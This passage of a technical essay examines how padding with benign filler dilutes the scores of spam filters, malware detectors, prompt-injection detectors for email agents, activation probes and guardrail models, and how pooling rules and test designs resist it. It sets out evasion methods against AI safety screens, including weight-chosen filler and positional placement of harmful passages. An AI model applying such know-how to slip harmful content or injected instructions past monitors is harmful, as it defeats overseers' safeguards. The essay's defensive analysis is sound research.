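The proof doesn't depend on the amount of filler or on what the attacker knows. In a linear filter, forbidding negative weights is enough. "Agenda", "invoice" and "Thursday" would then each have a weight of zero, and the spam message's score would stay at 4.5.

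The drawback is that the monotone filter also can't count benign words in favour of harmless items. An email from a real prize committee may contain "prize" and "claim" along with plenty of ordinary office words. The unrestricted filter can use the office words to clear it. The monotone filter's owner must either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss more spam.

Incer and colleagues measured this drawback on over a million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. An ordinary classifier caught 74.6% of malware with a 0.9% false-alarm rate, while the monotone one caught 61.9% with a 1.0% rate. They call the 13-point difference the "cost of security". Part of it comes from dropping features that an attacker could change in either direction, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They changed the features and the classifier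 together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, isolated the effect of the constraint by forbidding negative weights in models that were otherwise nearly the same. Their attacker knew everything about the model and could add anything:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, constrained |
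|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network on raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words to each message was enough to get all the 2006 spam past the ordinary filter, and four words were enough for the 2007 spam. The repair raised the miss rate for unpadded spam from 0.7% to 18% on the 2006 collection, a drawback that the accuracy column understates. The repair does far more harm than good if few spammers pad their messages, but it is well worth making if most do.

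### Where the guarantee leaks

The 0.6% in that table should have been zero. The neural network reads a fixed length of about two million bytes, and a special blank symbol fills the remaining space when a file is shorter. Malware in the training data tended to be shorter than benign software, so the network had learned to treat blanks as weak evidence of malware. Appending bytes, even random ones, replaced some of the blanks and so removed some of that evidence.

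Fleshman and colleagues suggest a simple fix for the blanks, but *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes another malware detector, cites later studies in which appending content still defeated the constrained network. In *Mal2GCN*'s own tests, constraining only one of the detector's two parts wasn't enough. Every step between the file and the score has to be monotone, including routine steps such as padding or truncating the input.

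Features can break the guarantee before the classifier runs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that histograms are usually not monotone. An attacker may be unable to remove a suspicious string, but can easily lower its proportion by adding other strings. The harmful share of a text is also a proportion, so a screen whose score follows it can't have this guarantee.

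Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. The proof builds those features from the robust detector's own scores, which limits the result's usefulness. Still, it means that any detector that completely resists padding is equivalent to a monotone classifier.

The proof also depends on what an attacker can do. Incer and colleagues assumed malware authors couldn't get a trusted software maker's signature, and limited the feature to well-known signers. Microsoft has since described criminals who impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates, and its own monotone models ignore certificates altogether. The proof remains valid in such cases, but defenders need to keep the list of things an attacker can't do up to date.

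### Getting the accuracy back

One way to recover the lost accuracy is to run both kinds of classifier. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either the ordinary or the monotone classifier did, and set stricter thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%. This caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. Padding can't hide the 56% that the monotone classifier caught, but an attacker could still get the other 17% through.

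Microsoft has used the same arrangement in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but they catch files that the ordinary models miss because of added clean features. One of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft is describing its own product, but its report is good evidence that real attackers were padding their malware.

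Herzog and colleagues try to avoid this drop in performance within a single model. They observe that linear models, and ordinary neural networks on the same kind of input, begin by adding up a contribution from each feature, which lets benign features cancel malicious ones. Their Android malware detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. New features can raise these maxima but never lower them, and the final step from the maxima to the score is monotone, so adding features can't lower the score. The network that produces the numbers doesn't have to be monotone, so it can still learn complicated distinctions. In tests over 30 months of apps, none of five families of padding attack evaded MalSets, and it kept the highest F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) under attack. It also matched the best detectors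 without an attack. If that holds elsewhere, the 13-point drop came from the older designs and is avoidable.

A monotone score also suits input that arrives piece by piece. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* uses one on the log of a running program, so a new line can never lower the program's malware score. A screen on a model's output also receives its input gradually when the answer is streamed. With a monotone score, though, later text could never reverse a false alarm raised early in the answer.

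All of this protects only against additions. An attacker can still remove or disguise the malicious part, which Fleshman and colleagues accept as the attacker's next step, though it takes more effort. Text poses a further problem because surrounding words can change what a passage is for, whereas unused code never makes a malicious program harmless. If a moderator pastes a threatening message and asks whether it breaks the rules, a strictly monotone screen that flags the message on its own must also flag the moderator's request. A provider might want this for some topics, such as synthesis instructions for a nerve agent, which are dangerous in any setting, but it would be a nuisance for harassment or fiction.

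### Padding emails to an AI assistant

The closest modern repeat of the spam experiments concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other material so that an AI model reading it follows them instead of its user's. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector for an assistant that can read and send email. Much of the detector is a linear classifier on words and word pairs. Other classifiers estimate how far an attack would get, such as whether it would trigger a tool, and further checks compare the user's request with the instructions in the email. A final logistic model combines the results into one risk score.

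Adding random benign emails to attacks did not reduce the detector's recall, and adding the benign emails it rated least risky had only a modest effect. But repeating words selected by their learned weights lowered recall at the detector's strict setting, with only a small amount of padding before or after the attack. The size of the drop was not reported.

The pattern from 2005 also holds for a detector built to protect a language model, where random filler is harmless but filler chosen with knowledge of the weights works. It holds even with the extra checks, which don't depend on single words in the same way. A tester who tried only random padding would have passed this detector.

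However, it is a small and fairly weak detector. At the strict setting it caught 2.33% of the attacks in one outside collection, so it is weak evidence about large guardrail models, which have no fixed weight for each word. The study also shows how negative weights might arise. When trained only on two attack collections, the text classifier flagged 65.2% of benign messages that resembled attacks. Adding examples of these hard negatives to the training data cut this to 0.6%. A linear classifier can learn to clear such messages by giving suspicious words less weight or by giving innocent words more negative weight, and the second way gives an attacker innocent words to add. Hashmi and colleagues didn't check which had happened.

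### Do the conditions for mimicry hold for AI screens?

Someone facing a misuse screen is in a different position from Wagner and Soto's attacker, and the position also differs between inputs and outputs:

| | Intrusion detector | Screen on inputs | Screen on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | System calls or other events | Text the model will read | Text the model has written |
| Who writes the filler | The attacker | The user, or an outsider whose text the model reads | The model |
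| What filler costs | Almost nothing | Fees or usage limits for long inputs | The same, and the model has to go along |
| Feedback | Unlimited tests on a copy | Usually whether the service blocked a request | Usually whether it stopped the answer |
| Does the harm survive? | Yes, with the right filler | Only if the model still acts on the request | Yes, if a person can find the passage |

Filler is easy to produce, but diluting a 100-word harmful request to 0.3% of an input takes more than 30,000 words of it, every time. The burden is far smaller for a spammer who needs only nine words, or for a malware author who appends an unused section once and ships a million copies.

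The risk of losing an account deters only users who pad their own requests. It doesn't deter someone who sends a padded email to another person's assistant, because that sender has no account to lose. An attacker who wants the model's output padded can't choose the filler word by word and has to ask for a long answer that contains the harmful part. That request is in the input, so it is available to a classifier that covers the whole exchange.

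A commercial screen's biggest advantage over the old spam filters is that attackers have a harder time getting feedback from it. Even the quick search in Lowd and Meek's experiments took thousands of test messages, which a provider that reviews accounts would probably notice. Microsoft makes this argument for scoring files in the cloud, where attackers must either skip testing or do it under observation. A provider loses this advantage if it relies on a guardrail model that anyone can download. A provider also can't keep its verdicts secret, since users have to learn that the service refused. Lowd and Meek considered giving deliberately unreliable verdicts but thought attackers would respond by sending more tests. They also needed no tests to find lists of 112 to 149 words that would work, so cutting off feedback makes padding harder but not impossible.

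The biggest difference between AI and these precedents is that padding an input can make the attack itself fail. A spam recipient skips the filler, and a computer never runs the unused section of a file, but a language model has to read everything and may lose track of the request. Hashmi and colleagues report how many padded emails their detector caught, but not how many would still have taken control of the assistant. Missing an attack that the model would have ignored does little harm, so the miss rate on padded inputs can overstate the danger. Harmful outputs remain usable when padded, because a person can pick the one paragraph they wanted out of a very long answer.

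## How the scoring rule decides what padding does

Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter failed when it split each email into two halves, because harmless words could fill a half. A probe scores much smaller parts, the individual tokens, and then combines thousands of scores into one. The rule for combining them largely determines whether padding can hide a harmful passage.

### Four pooling rules

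Call the token scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, positive for tokens that look harmful and negative for tokens that look benign. Four common rules turn them into a score for the whole text:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ *s*ₜ / *n* |
| Softmax attention | Σ exp(*a*ₜ) *s*ₜ / Σ exp(*a*ₜ) |
| Maximum | maxₜ *s*ₜ |
| Rolling window | maxₜ *m*ₜ, where *m*ₜ is the mean of the *w* scores ending at token *t* |

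In the attention rule, the probe learns to compute a second number for each token, *a*ₜ, which sets the token's weight. Raising *a*ₜ by one multiplies that weight by about 2.7 relative to the other tokens. The rolling-window rule averages over short stretches of text and keeps the highest average.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared all four rules on Llama-3.3-70B and was probably the first to use the rolling-window rule for probes. It also tested using only the last token's score, which makes the result depend entirely on what the probe can detect at the end of the text.

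### Fifty harmful tokens

Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, each scoring +4, every benign token scores −2, and the screen flags any text that scores above 0. On its own, the passage scores +4 under all four rules.

With *B* tokens of filler, the mean is (200 − 2*B*) / (50 + *B*). It reaches zero at *B* = 100, about one paragraph of filler, so the screen stops flagging once the text is longer than 150 tokens.

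For the attention rule, suppose that *a*ₜ is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for benign ones. Each harmful token then has exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of a benign one. The score reaches zero when 2*B* = 50 × 148.4 × 4, which gives about 14,840 tokens of filler and a text of nearly 14,900 tokens. Padding can therefore still bring the score to zero, but it takes about 148 times as much filler as under the mean rule.

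The maximum stays at +4 however long the text gets. So does the score from a rolling window of ten tokens, because some windows lie entirely inside the harmful passage. The window has to be short, because one longer than 150 tokens would always contain more than 100 tokens of filler and would fail for the same reason as the mean.

| Length of text | Mean | Attention, gap of 5 | Maximum | Rolling window of 10 |
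|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | −1.70 | 3.32 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 | −1.97 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000 | −1.997 | −1.59 | 4 | 4 |
| 900,000 | −1.9997 | −1.95 | 4 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold wouldn't make mean scoring effective. At 900,000 tokens, the text with the harmful passage scores only 0.0003 higher than a text with no harmful content. Real benign texts differ from each other by far more than that, so any threshold low enough to catch the passage would also flag a large share of harmless documents.

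The attention rule could in principle handle long texts if the probe learned a bigger gap. In this example, the amount of filler it tolerates is 100 × exp(*g*), where *g* is the gap. A gap of 4.6 is enough for texts of up to 10,000 tokens, while a million tokens requires 9.2. Training only on short texts does little to push the probe toward the bigger gap, because the smaller one already classifies those texts correctly.

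The maximum and the short window are sensitive to noise instead. One benign token that happens to score +4 makes the maximum flag the whole text, and a longer text has more tokens that might score that high. A ten-token window flags the text only if it contains at least four such tokens, because three of them and seven ordinary ones average −0.2. Averaging over a few tokens removes isolated errors without letting distant filler affect the result.

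All of this assumes that padding leaves the scores of the harmful tokens unchanged. That holds for filler placed after the passage, because a standard language model computes its activations at each token from only that token and the ones before it. Adding such filler can't lower the maximum score, so the maximum is monotone in this case, like the malware classifiers that Incer and colleagues built. Filler placed before the passage can change the activations, and therefore the scores, so we can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether the maximum will drop.

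### Google DeepMind's test on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues provide the best test so far of how dilution affects pooling rules. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to their appendix, the training set had 1,928 short attack requests (under 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They used no long texts to train the probes or choose the threshold. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

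The long test inputs were made by asking Gemini to recall public code repositories related to a request, then adding these until the text was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The benign inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained an ordinary coding request. The attack inputs contained a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. In a million-token input, a 1,000-token harmful request would be diluted to about 0.1% of the text.

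| Screen | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe scored with maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Probe trained and scored with maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
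| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The probes failed in the order the arithmetic predicts. The mean probe missed almost every diluted attack, although it caught 86% of the short ones. The attention probe did only slightly better. The selected probe, which takes an attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and keeps the highest average, missed about 3% of the diluted attacks. It missed fewer long attacks than short ones, but the two sets used different harmful requests, so those rates aren't directly comparable.

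In the paper's table, the attention probe flagged none of the benign long inputs and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. The paper's text contradicts this. It says that attention probes overtrigger on long inputs, raising too many false alarms, and gives this overtriggering as the reason for switching to the maximum. The table is more reliable because it agrees with the arithmetic and with a later sentence in the paper, which says that the maximum prevents dilution.

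#### The false alarms of the maximum

Scoring with the maximum causes overtriggering. A probe trained with attention but scored with the maximum missed no long attacks, but it flagged 43.97% of the benign long inputs, too many for any provider to use it as the only screen. A design with twice as many sets of weights flagged 82.14%.

The threshold is partly responsible. Kramár and colleagues chose it using short texts, where the maximum is taken over far fewer tokens and so tends to be lower. In an appendix, they repeat the experiment with a weight of 1 on misses instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The same design then flagged only 3.82% of the benign long inputs and missed 2.16% of the long attacks, but it missed 24.13% of the short attacks, up from 8.35%. The same threshold applied to texts of a few hundred tokens and texts of a million, and no setting they reported for this rule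 worked well on both.

Changing the weights did not help the mean and attention probes. With the new weights, they missed 100% and 92.21% of the long attacks, so an unlucky threshold doesn't explain their failure.

An earlier repair for the mean comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They observed that on long inputs noise drowns the signal from a small dangerous part. Their probe keeps a moving average of the token scores,

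*E*ₜ = 0.5 *s*ₜ + 0.5 *E*ₜ₋₁

and uses its highest value. They trained it in exactly the same way as their mean probe, so the pooling rule accounts for the whole difference between the two. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which needs 0.6% of the main model's computation. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers that need 2% and 9%.

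In the DeepMind tests, this rule cut the miss rate on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, but it flagged 13.55% of the benign long inputs. These false positives probably occur because the latest three tokens carry seven-eighths of the weight, which makes the rule close to a plain maximum. In the example with fifty harmful tokens, a single stray +4 among scores of −2 would raise the moving average to +1 and cause the input to be flagged.

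#### How far to trust the numbers

The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its test set, but the miss rates in the table above all correspond to whole numbers out of 231. The team removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which may explain the smaller number. If 231 is right, the selected probe missed seven attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fourteen, and the mean probe missed 229. The selected probe is clearly better than the mean probe, but the difference between seven and fourteen is too small to show that it is better than Gemini.

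Some of the harmful requests came after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and the rules based on short stretches still caught nearly all of them. That much filler therefore did not erase the signal from the model's activations, a possibility the arithmetic had left open. The best evidence comes from designs with few false alarms, since a screen that flags nearly half of all long inputs would catch many attacks by accident. One rolling-window probe, scored with the maximum, missed 1.73% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.85%. But Kramár and colleagues don't break the results down by position, and they used related code as filler rather than text chosen to disturb the probe.

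The prompted Gemini models, all from 2025, have no separate pooling rule, so how they treat a small harmful part depends on how they process text internally. Flash and Pro detected long attacks about as well as short ones, but Flash Lite, the smallest, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. So a general-purpose model can detect long attacks well without special training, but a developer can't assume that it will from its results on short texts.

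Testing only on short texts would also have led to choosing the wrong probe. Kramár and colleagues compared their designs on public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news, where the test texts resembled the training texts. The ordinary attention probe scored highest, slightly ahead of the rolling-window versions. Lowd and Meek had found a similar pattern with spam, where the more accurate filter was easier to evade with padding. An attention probe also trained on long texts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training it took much more computation.

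#### What an automated search found

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The two designs the team examined both replaced attention with maxima. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of benign long inputs. The search used feedback from some long texts, which gives these designs an advantage over the others in the comparison.

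A search arrived at the maximum on its own, which is some evidence in its favour. But the later design combines its maxima and minima in a final weighted sum, and the published outline does not require the weights to be positive. With a negative weight, filler that raises a maximum would lower the final score. Getting the guarantee that monotone malware classifiers offer therefore requires checking this last step as well as the pooling rule.

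### Scoring while the model writes

The DeepMind study covers only inputs. On an output, a screen can compute the pooled score of the tokens so far after each new token, and the service can stop the answer the first time that score crosses the threshold. Whether the screen fires therefore depends on the highest score reached at any point. Later filler can't undo this, even if the pooled score is a mean, because the answer has already ended.

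Filler placed before the harmful passage still works against a running mean. If an answer opens with the harmful passage from the example, the running mean is +4 at the first token, and the service stops the answer there. If more than 100 benign tokens come first, the running mean never rises above zero. For attention with a gap of 5, the threshold is about 14,840 benign tokens. A harmless introduction of that length is plausible in a long answer, and if the screen also pools over the input, a long document at the start of the conversation has the same effect.

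A formula that Kramár and colleagues derive for running an attention probe cheaply shows why. After each new token, the running score *A* changes by

*β* × (*s*ₜ − *A*)

where *β* is exp(*a*ₜ) divided by the sum of all such terms so far. The probe only has to store *A* and that sum, so it needn't go back over earlier tokens. But the sum grows with every token, which means that *β* tends to shrink. After 20,000 benign tokens, a harmful token with a gap of 5 moves the score less than 1% of the way towards its own value. In a moving average with a fixed weight of 0.5, it moves the score halfway however much text came before.

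Published designs from the big developers all limit how much earlier text can affect the score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Anthropic uses a moving average, Google takes the maximum over short windows, and OpenAI combines attention with a decay.

#### Stopping the text in time

Stopping a response only helps if the text hasn't already reached the user. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can abort a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation without delaying the response, so the model may write more before the verdict arrives. Inline probes can also time out, and the operator has to decide beforehand whether to let the text through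 when that happens.

Holding text back until it is scored slows a model little enough to be practical. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI released each token from their model Beam only after its probe score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a graphics processor with the model, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%.

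Their probe, ICP, keeps a small internal state that it updates with each token. They compared it with other designs on 6,282 recorded sessions in which a model used tools. The sessions had a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. A more elaborate language-model procedure had divided each session into requests, actions and explanations, and labelled these chunks harmful or harmless. The probes covered both the user's and the model's sides of each session.

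The attention probe was trained on the same long sessions as ICP, and it did not collapse as DeepMind's did. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it detected 93.0% of harmful sessions, against 94.1% for ICP. It was less accurate at locating the harm within a session, catching 88.4% of harmful chunks and flagging 16.73% of harmless ones, while ICP caught 93.1% and flagged 10.83%. A running average over the whole past probably reacts too slowly to separate a harmful step from a harmless one just after it.

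The attention probe falsely flagged 1.62% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, while ICP falsely flagged 0.56%. ICP also flagged fewer of the sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, although the margins of error were wide.

In these tests, ICP first raised an alarm during or before the first harmful chunk in 1,865 of 2,828 harmful sessions, or about two-thirds. In 795 the first alarm came later, and in 168 there was none. A late alarm isn't always a failure, because the first harmful chunk may be the user's request and the model may not have helped yet. But if the harmful step has already happened, it doesn't help that later filler can't cancel the alarm.

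All the screens in the comparison, including language models that read the text, became worse at detecting harmful chunks as more text came before them. Alfano and colleagues warn that the long sessions also differed in content, so length may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a token's score as independent of the text before it.

### How Anthropic trains its probes

Anthropic's newer probes score an exchange while the model is writing its answer. They are linear, with one learned weight for each activation, and use activations from every layer of the model. Two changes to their training adapt them to scoring during generation.

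The first is smoothing. During training, the probe replaces each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens,

*z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

so that a single stray token can't condemn a whole exchange. With the scores from the earlier example, at least six of the 16 tokens would have to look harmful. In use, Anthropic switches to a moving average, which behaves similarly and requires only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

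Smoothing can make a screen miss very short harmful passages. Five tokens at +4 among eleven at −2 average slightly below zero, so the example screen would not flag them. This probably matters little for detailed instructions, which run to hundreds of tokens, but it could matter for a harmful request of a few words.

The other change is to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Anthropic labels a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to estimate the probability of harm at every token. Two exchanges can have the same harmless opening before one of them turns harmful, so that opening appears in training with both labels. If every token counts equally in the loss, training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the opening, which is too high because nothing harmful has happened yet.

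Anthropic therefore weights the error at each token by

exp(*z*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ / *τ*)

where *τ*, the temperature, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Anthropic used a value of 1. Take a harmful exchange with 100 opening tokens at −2 and 50 harmful tokens at +4, and treat these as scores after smoothing. The opening then gets only about 0.5% of the total weight, so the probe can call it harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts the most weight on whatever looks most harmful. Training then concentrates on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm, which is right for a system where one alarm stops the answer.

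Anthropic tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set each screen to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most. The finished probe, which reads all layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks. Anthropic counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point in the answer, and notes that this may understate the attack success rate.

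Anthropic cut the exchanges in this test to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't cover dilution on the scale of the DeepMind study. The weighted loss also has a limit, because it is a softmax like the attention rule. At a temperature of 1, about 20,000 benign tokens at −2 would together carry as much weight as the 50 harmful tokens at +4. In much longer training examples, most of the weight would go to the filler, and the probe would again learn to score harmless text as harmful.

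A lower temperature raises this limit far above what any real text would reach. Alfano and colleagues use 0.1, which makes the weighting nearly the same as taking the highest score. They also apply the weighting within each labelled chunk instead of across a whole session, so filler elsewhere in the session can't take weight away from the harmful part.

They tested those finer labels by training otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one per session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes with chunk labels scored about 0.9 at finding harmful requests, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for those with session labels. The probes with session labels were slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, at about 0.96 against 0.94. A developer who only needs to send suspicious sessions for review could therefore skip labelling every chunk. Chunk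 labels matter much more for a screen that has to interrupt an answer at the right moment.

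## Measuring what dilution does to a screen

A guardrail model reads the whole text and writes a label, with no pooling rule that a tester can inspect. The arithmetic that predicts how a probe fails therefore can't predict how a guardrail will label a long document with one harmful paragraph, so testers have to measure it. The most thorough public measurement is LongGuard, in which Chen and colleagues ran 15 configurations of open guardrails on texts of up to 32,768 words. With a few changes, its design is a good template for testing any screen.

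### Building the test texts

The tester starts by deciding what the attacker controls. In a dilution test, the attacker chooses the filler, its length and the position of the harmful passage, but can't change the passage, the screen's instructions or its thresholds. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) specified the attacker's control in a similar way before comparing eight systems, and also stated what the attacker knows. Its default attacker has read the questions the screen answers, because the vendor publishes them. Filler picked without knowledge of the screen gives only a lower bound on the miss rate. The email detector described earlier, for example, withstood random padding but failed against padding chosen using its weights.

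The tester next needs harmful and benign passages. Chen and colleagues drew about 15,200 from 17 existing safety test sets. Some were prompts, and others were model answers paired with their prompts. The tester should first run every passage through the screen on its own, because a passage that the screen misses without filler can't be used to measure the effect of dilution. Li and colleagues count only items that a system had flagged in their original form. Chen and colleagues count all items, so their recall figures include misses that would occur without filler.

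The filler has to be harmless, or the label on the finished text will be wrong. The LongGuard team cut 500,000 Wikipedia articles into chunks of at most 2,048 characters, ran a group of guardrails over them and discarded any chunk that at least one marked unsafe. Text that has passed several guardrails is less likely than ordinary text to set off a false alarm, so those guardrails will show a lower false-alarm rate on long benign texts than they would in use. Measuring a realistic rate requires a second set of long texts that no screen has filtered.

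To place a 100-word passage 25% of the way into a 4,096-word text, the tester puts 999 words of filler before the passage and 2,997 after it. LongGuard uses eight text lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, five positions from the very start to the very end, and filler chosen either at random or by similarity to the passage. This produced 30,400 texts, of which 17,600 contained a harmful passage and 12,800 a benign one.

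The tester should also log how much of each text the screen received. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a description of an open guardrail, most guardrails have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and the operator has to deal with anything longer. If the software around the screen cuts the text off, the screen will miss every passage beyond the cut. That fault is serious, but it is different from dilution and much easier to fix.

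### Separating length from harmful share

Adding filler both lengthens a text and lowers the share of it that is harmful. A screen might fail for either reason, and the remedies differ, so the test needs a control that separates the two effects.

LongGuard's control fills the whole text, up to 32,768 words, with copies of the harmful passage, so the text gets longer while the harmful share stays at 100%. If recall stays high with copies but drops sharply with benign filler, length alone can't be the cause of the drop.

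This control is reasonable but imperfect. A text with 300 copies of a harmful request gives a guardrail 300 chances to notice it, which should make detection easier as the text grows, so any fall in recall probably understates the effect of length. But endless repetition is also unusual and may itself confuse a guardrail. A tester could add a second control that holds the harmful share at, say, 5%, by comparing a 50-word harmful passage in a 1,000-word text with a 500-word passage in a 10,000-word text.

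An alternative is to hide the filler from the model while keeping its length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens, so that the model couldn't attend to them, but left gaps of the same size in the position numbering. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 masked tokens, and the researchers concluded that length by itself reduces performance.

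Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested masking as a control for length with a simple retrieval task. The prompt contains the sentence "the secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by neutral filler, and ends by asking for the code. At 32,000 tokens, a small Qwen model answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time with the filler visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time with the same filler masked. Masking itself evidently lowers accuracy, probably because such gaps never appear in training, so it is a poor control for length.

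### Long benign texts and repeated runs

Without long benign texts in the test, a screen that rejects too much can look like a good one. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a language model checked an AI agent's planned actions before they ran, in batches of one to eight actions. As the batches grew from one to eight, the checker caught 97.0% of the bad ones, up from 76.5%, but only because it was rejecting nearly everything, including 93.5% of the clean ones, up from 41.9%.

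Guardrails mostly err on padded text by missing harmful content, and the test has to be able to show this as well as false alarms. If a screen flags less of everything as texts grow longer, its false-alarm rate falls while it misses more harmful content.

The last step is to resend some items unchanged. Language models often give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0, and its verdicts changed 6.4% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average of 13.6% for similar comparisons, and a majority vote there took 11 repeats on average to reliably match the verdict from 50.

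Li and colleagues measured this for safety verdicts. They tested Jev, a product of TypeSafe AI that generates no text and instead returns probabilities for questions the developer has set in advance, against five large language models acting as judges. Each judge screened 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones that resemble them, and then received all 200 twice more:

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Verdicts changed on a re-run |
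|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% |

If padding gets 5% of flagged requests past Jev, that would be a real effect, but the same result against GLM-5.1 could be due to variation between runs. The percentages in the last column count verdicts that changed in either direction, on both harmful and benign requests. A stricter comparison would count only the harmful requests that the judge flagged the first time and passed the second, since that is the change an attacker wants.

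If a screen provides scores, a tester should record them as well as the verdicts. Jev's severity score changed on 75% of re-runs, while its verdict changed on 1%. Padding might likewise shift every score slightly without changing any verdict, which would be an early warning.

### Recall in LongGuard

Averaged over the 15 configurations, recall on harmful texts fell by about 50 percentage points between 256 and 32,768 words. The configurations represent 13 guardrails, because two versions of Qwen3Guard appear both in a strict form, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and in a loose form, which doesn't. Ten of the 15 rows show the range:

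| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms, 256 words | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 78.59% | 68.91% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 74.41% | 50.32% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.36% | 63.32% | 50.18% | 44.50% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.86% | 79.95% | 62.82% | 33.45% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
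| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.41% | 17.09% | 21.68% | 25.09% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 78.05% | 36.91% | 14.09% | 16.86% | 13.7% | 45.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 15.68% | 14.50% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 55.50% | 9.09% | 6.95% | 7.27% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 2.27% | 0.09% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |

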